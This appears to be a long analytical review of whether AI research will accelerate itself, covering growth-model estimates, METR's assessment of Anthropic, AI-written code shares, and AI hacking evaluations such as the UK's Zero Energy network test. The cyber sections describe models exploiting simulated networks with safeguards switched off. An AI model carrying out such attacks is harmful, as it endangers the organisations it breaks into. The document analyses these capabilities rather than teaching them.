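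Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. The 0.92 estimate combines one estimate of how efficiently models run, based on a few open models, with three estimates of how efficiently companies train them. Using only the first of these, 1.17, would raise r to 1.36. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model, would raise r to 2.7, but some of that fall may come from cheaper hardware.

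The model leaves out the computing power that companies use to train models and run experiments. This omission is serious because a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Published estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments range from not at all to quite easily. Forethought answers that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can test more ideas over time. The data on staff have a similar problem, because the leading companies were buying many more chips as they hired. If the chips produced much of the progress, the return on research labour is lower than 1.07.

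### Rising costs

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

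An explosion can still happen if each doubling of software quality takes more work than the last, as long as the work needed less than doubles each time. When r is 2, for example, the work needed rises by 41% with each doubling, and progress still accelerates. Total spending is an imperfect guide to a software explosion because companies spend heavily on chips, and the model holds the number of chips fixed.

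In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Smith's summary, Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. In a second post, Naam argued that large groups of AI agents working together achieve less than many people believe.

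Tadepalli's central estimate, from a different model, puts the loop almost exactly at the threshold, while Naam thinks it falls far short. With so much disagreement, neither result deserves much confidence. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needs better data. One of his arguments has already weakened, because he saw no sign of acceleration in September, but Garicano and Imas did two months later, and METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI.

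Even if AI speeds up its own research only a little, progress could still be fast, because companies can keep adding chips and staff. Smith, who is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Growth models treat research as a quantity, but much of the disagreement is about the daily work of AI researchers. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building AI but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must be able to keep building their successors, each generation must bring larger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction prevents all three from being met. As companies assign more agents and chips to a problem, more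 of the work is wasted or repeated.

One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score. They can already run experiments on their own to lower a model's prediction error. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful to its users, and the best researchers can make many separate improvements work together. In post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty to the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers must gain without making the model worse at other things. By October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he expected models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He thought this would make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different.

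Narayanan also expects people to remain the bottleneck. He writes that companies will hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential. In Tadepalli's model, the explosion could not sustain itself if people always had to do 5% of the research. But the whole human staff could then concentrate on that 5%, and with unlimited AI labour for the rest, research output could still reach about 2,000 times what the staff could produce alone. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the limit would be about 70 times.

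In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

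Patel accepts that AI has been better at settling well-defined questions than at asking deep new ones. This is a shortcoming in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject and value new concepts more than lists of solved problems. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, whatever the theory behind it. Patient trial and error and wide reading in neighbouring fields would therefore be worth more to them than to mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about its main component, a method called attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have put the design together two years earlier.

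Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good score is most of the work of building AGI. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that real advances tend to improve many measures at once. For example, researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for images.

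Patel also answers Wu's argument that progress depends on good data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Changes in the data explained more of the improvement than changes in the designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning specialists can do that work without expertise in any other field.

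Patel's best point is that AI companies do not need new theory for its own sake. His analogy is weaker on how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing an idea about training means training a model, and what works in a small model may fail in a large one. The transformer is also an example chosen with hindsight, since people forget the ideas that improved one score and were useful for nothing else, which are the ideas Lambert has doubts about.

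Some of the best-informed people disagree less than these arguments suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, whose work on chess gave the lowest estimate in the table above, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Both meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either number was high enough for society to need a plan.

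### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI must learn much of its work inside real organisations does not depend on r. General-purpose models have made some applications much easier to develop, such as translation programs, which are now almost trivial to build. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this trend will continue until one system can do everything without further development, because it has not held for work such as driving. They think an AI system would have to learn to run a hospital or reform a tax system partly by doing it, at whatever speed institutions allowed.

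This argument gives little reason to doubt the loop itself. A system needs practice at AI research to get better at it, and an AI company can provide plenty, along with expert staff to correct mistakes. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the company could end up with a system that is extraordinarily good at AI research. The same system might also excel at any other task whose results a computer can check, including some dangerous ones, such as breaking into other computers. But it would not automatically be any better at managing a hospital ward or negotiating with a trade union.

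The AI Futures Project expects the loop to remove this limit too, by producing systems that learn from much less data, and sees no reason for that improvement to stop at the human level. Patel makes a similar argument. He concedes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do his video editor's job. He thinks automated research would compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and that the resulting systems would be able to learn new work as people do.

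Researchers could test this without waiting for an intelligence explosion. They could choose a job that developers have not trained their models to do or collected user data on, and measure how much supervised practice each new model needs before it performs as well as a competent new employee. If the practice needed fell steeply from one generation to the next, Narayanan and Kapoor's limit would soon stop mattering, because one cooperative workplace could teach a system the job and the developer could copy what that system had learned to every other system. If AI became far better at AI research while the practice needed hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about where the limit lies.

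Current evidence is not enough to distinguish between the two. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows rapid progress on varied paid work, but developers may have trained their models on similar projects or learned from how customers use them. Patel's unfamiliar video game is closer to the right test, though players get immediate feedback in most games, unlike workers in most jobs.

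## Measurements from inside AI companies

Any estimate of whether AI research will speed itself up depends on how much AI already speeds it up, and until recently outsiders could only guess. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let an outside team study its internal records. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also published their own figures. The decoupling reply is correct only if AI capability inside such companies exceeds what the public can see and use, and these records are the most direct test of that.

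### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

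*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. METR's team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and checkable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

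### How the index works

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, that combines many benchmarks into one scale. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail almost all of a hard test and later models pass almost all of an easy one. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, and uses an S-shaped curve to relate the gap between them to the model's score. If a new model raises the score on one test from 50% to 90%, and on a harder test from 5% to 30%, the two improvements imply nearly the same gain in ability, provided the curve is equally steep for both tests.

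METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models counted too. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Nobody can directly observe how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the hardest tests are closer together in difficulty than the index's scale implies, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. This wider range better reflects what the index can establish, and a result of 1.1 would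 mean almost no acceleration.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another possibility is that other companies have sped up less.

Another question is whether progress became faster or just jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos, a powerful model Anthropic announced in April 2026, with no other change in pace. But the scores of unreleased models kept rising quickly after that, which makes the single-jump explanation hard to defend. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*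 (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change.

Whichever description is right, anyone who watched only public releases would have missed much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration, because Anthropic's employees were already using models that outsiders could not test. This supports the decoupling reply more directly than any growth model does, though it concerns a lead of about one model generation, not a sudden leap to superintelligence.

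### From faster programming to faster progress

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, calculate from METR's numbers that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

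Other figures from Anthropic are far larger. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as before 2025. By the third quarter the company put the figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which describes Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

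| What grew at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | More than 45 |
| Staff members' estimate of their own speed with AI, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Rate of improvement on the capability index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 |

The amount of code is the weakest of these measures. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The jump from 8 to more than 45 within a quarter, even with slightly different starting points, suggests that the count now depends more on how engineers use AI than on how much research they finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold figure to estimate the effect on research. He calculated that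 if each line was as good as it had been before 2025, standard economic models implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about the risk of automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The twelvefold figure comes from even less formal polls, in which employees voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

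In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nonetheless argues that doubling progress would require a large speed-up of researchers. Cotra has since joined METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her calculation has three steps.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
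2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments do not speed up, labour must increase by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

The result is close to the employees' answers in the polls, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much. The second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour can make up for scarce experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, so the threefold gain in the first step would be impossible.

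METR's estimate is useful evidence about bottlenecks. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling of progress through extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists support. This holds only if AI labour caused most of the doubling. He also thinks a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later.

Seven months earlier, some specialists thought such speed-ups were very unlikely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered what would follow if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do four hours of work every hour. Its author doubted that this was happening and wrote that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he believed it.

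### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can therefore examine the capability index but not most of the case for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled everything. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it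 was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

METR's judgement still deserves some weight. METR had access to the evidence and was not paid for its conclusion, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. A company about to sell shares may want to appear to be making rapid progress, but Anthropic had also promised to treat a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign.

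That promise makes small differences around a twofold speedup important. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, though Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

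METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. In its share filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it is hard to judge partly because METR used a different baseline. Cotra explains that the threshold refers to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared the latest year with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

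### Who leads the research

Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic has also estimated how much of its overall research and development Claude leads. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may share blind spots with the systems they rated. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the rise is probably better evidence than the 26% itself.

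Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the share filing. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed this code instead of typing it, so their work shifted rather than disappeared, as the weak-link models would predict. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, because Claude produced code faster than people could check it.

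A high share of AI-written code may mean little for the pace of progress. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

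Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression in an interview that appeared a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Such help can be important without making the whole laboratory progress faster than its past trend. Still, a steady index is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. New models might have changed Google's pace since October, but it would take a newer index reading to show that.

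Both companies could be right about themselves, since they use different indices, employ AI differently and may have different bottlenecks. But Google's result makes it risky to treat Anthropic as typical of AI companies, let alone of the economy. Google's result also fits the lower estimate that METR obtained across all developers.

### Tasks with clear answers

Both companies' indices depend on benchmarks, which favour questions whose answers are easy to score. Lorica (2026) raises this concern about METR's assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but still considers its central finding significant. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had a similar limitation. It found that progress had sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned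 that there might not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose results are harder to check.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, is an update on publicly available models. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require research judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that models can complete has continued to grow exponentially for some abilities.

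The models did much worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, an ordinary part of METR's own work, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the open-ended results did not surprise him.

AI research depends heavily on the missing skill. A model can run an experiment and report whether the score went up, but someone has to decide which experiment deserves a week of expensive computing time. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. The tests covered only public models, and unreleased ones might do better. But the researchers rejected every design, so unreleased models would have to do much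 better to replace those researchers.

### Delegation, automation and acceleration

Arvind Narayanan argued in his September 2026 note that people too readily infer an intelligence explosion from AI doing many research tasks. In his view, researchers can delegate tasks to AI without automating research, research can be automated without progress speeding up, and progress can speed up without an explosion. METR's assessment, published after his note, supports some of these distinctions better than others.

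The evidence supports what he says about delegation. At Anthropic, people still direct and review the code that Claude writes, and at Google DeepMind a person is involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes. The models' failure to design a useful evaluation also fits his view that people will keep the work that nobody can specify in advance. But this is changing quickly. Employees told METR about early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, and Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

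The evidence on automation and progress is less favorable to Narayanan. Google DeepMind is a good example of extensive AI coding without measurable acceleration. But if METR is right, Anthropic sped up while people still led most of its research. Narayanan is still right that automation and acceleration are different things, but acceleration can apparently come first. METR had made this point in May, when it objected that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

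Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress. His argument that science can slow down while individual scientists produce more is a good objection to counting lines of code or asking employees how fast they feel they are working. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which measures the models the whole company produced. It would be just as strong there if Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast only at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

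He is still right that faster progress is not yet an explosion. A company could double its speed once and then stay at the new pace. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing throughout the period METR studied, so its record cannot show whether better software alone would keep progress accelerating. Davidson raised his estimate of how much research labour better models add, but only slightly changed his view of how far extra labour can overcome a shortage of computing power. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he had thought, but "far from inevitable". Lifland and colleagues go further and now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

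Anthropic's rapid adoption of its own models is easier to establish than its rate of progress, and it shows that organisations do not always need decades to put AI to work. In the United States, generative AI assisted with 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic. But one would expect AI companies to adopt AI quickly under Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. These companies' engineers build the tools they use and can usually undo a mistake in experimental code without harming anyone. Much of their work also produces a score that a computer can check. Few hospitals, schools or law firms have all of these advantages, so their adoption of AI could remain slow even if Anthropic's pace doubled again.

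## Harms that need only a few users

Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could do great damage with it long before then. This version of the decoupling reply requires only a system that can cause serious harm and a few people who want to use it that way, so it does not depend on AI speeding up its own research. Computer security offers the best evidence, because testers have measured the relevant abilities closely and both attackers and defenders already use AI.

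### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair important software before others obtained similar models. The policy institute IAPS calls this a differential access programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

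Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and its release had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two separate skills that an attacker needs: finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and exploiting them to make the software do something unauthorised.

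Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked similar partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests.

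The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

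### The UK's hardest simulated network

In April, Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test that simulates an attack on a small company with weak defences. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that designed the test, then built harder ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in.

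OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

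Several of the test conditions in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) made the attack easier than a real one.

| Condition | Difference from an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards | OpenAI's public versions refuse or limit help with hacking |
| No security team watched the network | A real team might notice the attack and stop it |
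| A setup error opened more internal systems to the models than intended | The models started as if they already had a foothold, though they had no login details |
| The models had no internet access | Real attackers can look things up |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |

The absence of a security team matters especially because the models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's later success against Zero Energy suggests that this limit is weakening, at least when nobody is monitoring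 the target.

The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. All 23 successful runs were against the same network, so they show that the models are reliable, but not that they can break into every network. Still, $168 is trivial for a criminal group, and many schools and small companies have nobody watching their networks.

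### Why slow defenders raise the risk

A patch, which repairs a software flaw, has to spread like any other technology. The developer writes it once, but every organisation that uses the software must then install it, often after checking that it will not break something else. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow institutions applies fully to installation. An attacker does not have to go through that process and needs only one organisation that has not yet installed the patch.

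Suppose that every two weeks, half of the organisations still exposed to a flaw install the patch. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, 23% of the organisations are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts the 30 days to one, 95% are still exposed, even though organisations install the patch as quickly as before. To bring the figure back to 23%, half of those still exposed would have to install the patch every 11 hours.

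Defenders can use AI too, but they may have to use it more cautiously. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued this in September 2026, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders also have to keep their organisations running. An attacker whose AI agent fails can usually try again, while a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a server has caused an outage. Narayanan has argued that people trust AI agents sooner where errors have minor consequences. By that reasoning, attackers are likely to adopt them before defenders do.

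### The outages of November 2026

Rushing out patches can also do damage. Within one month, outages disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by an attack. They connect the outages to AI only indirectly, in that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered and can introduce new faults in the process.

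The link to patching is clearest at the NSA, whose internal classified network was disrupted for three days after maintenance on PHP, a common programming language. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after patching. But Matishak noted in an earlier article that it was not publicly known whether AI or a person had found the flaw. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade and said that AI was not the cause. Officials denied that the NSA's trouble was connected to the problems with Microsoft products, air travel and online banking.

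Some security experts still think the surge in patches probably caused part of the disruption. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as the year before. Rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. According to Geller's *'What the hell is going on?'* (2026), businesses will also struggle to upgrade ageing systems not designed for current threats.

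The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI is attacking infrastructure, but they help explain why defenders are slow. Testing a patch for two weeks leaves an organisation open to attack during that time, while installing it immediately risks causing an outage.

### Attacks so far

For most of 2026, patches increased much faster than attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of new vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

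Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining cheap open models with software written for security testing. Attackers reportedly used one such program in a breach at the European Commission. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

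These attacks only partly fit the decoupling reply. They happened without AI first transforming the wider economy, but the attackers used models that anyone could obtain, rather than an exceptional system held by a handful of people. Even the attackers took time to adopt these models. So far, the observed harm has come more from the spread of moderately capable AI than from secret use of the best models.

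### Governments and armed forces

Much less is public about how governments and armed forces use AI, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges it does not know all the details of military use. The $800 million in US defence contracts awarded to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025 is less than a thousandth of one year's US defence budget. The US government has since designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which suggests a large contract does not guarantee steady adoption.

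In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. The warning reveals little about the agencies' own use of AI. They keep such work secret, so the lack of public evidence is almost no indication of how far they have gone.

Armies have long procurement and training processes, so they are the kind of institution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly. A small army unit that breaks into foreign networks is more like an AI company, because its members are skilled, work out of public view and can often try again after a failure. Such units could plausibly adopt new models within weeks, while the rest of the army takes years.

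Some of the dangers on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list need only a few users, while others need wide adoption. A few specialists could use AI to disable another country's power grid. But a ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would have to deploy them throughout an army and a bureaucracy. Slow adoption would delay that, unless the AI systems greatly sped up their own deployment.

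### The normal technology reply

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a capable system is not necessarily a powerful one. Zero Energy illustrates their point. The models succeeded, but they started with a foothold and faced no opponents, and the test did not measure whether they could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network.

The AI Futures Project thinks that talk of power obscures the importance of intelligence. Its members accept that nobody can sensibly rank Mozart and Einstein by intelligence, but they argue that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that a difference that large matters even if nobody can measure it exactly. This is a fair point about systems far beyond human ability, though it does not show that such systems are coming.

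A more immediate problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that attackers are among the people who decide how much power to give an AI system. A hospital can refuse to let an AI agent change prescriptions, but it can't decide what a criminal's agent is allowed to try. It can limit that agent's power only through its own defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to such defences in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that nobody can learn from text alone, so society can intervene at each of these points. For cyberattacks, the argument depends more on defenders benefiting from the same tools that attackers use.

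Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches automatically for vulnerabilities. Such programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. The programs mostly strengthened defence, because defenders funded much of their development and had better access to the systems they were testing. Restricting the tools would have taken them away from the people fixing the flaws.

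This precedent is strongest for finding vulnerabilities, where Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos Preview was a large advance. The model was clearly much better at exploiting them, which the older search tools mostly left to human experts. Defenders also benefit from that skill, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. But only attackers need an exploit, because defenders can repair a known flaw without one. The model's skill at exploitation may therefore help attackers more than the older tools did.

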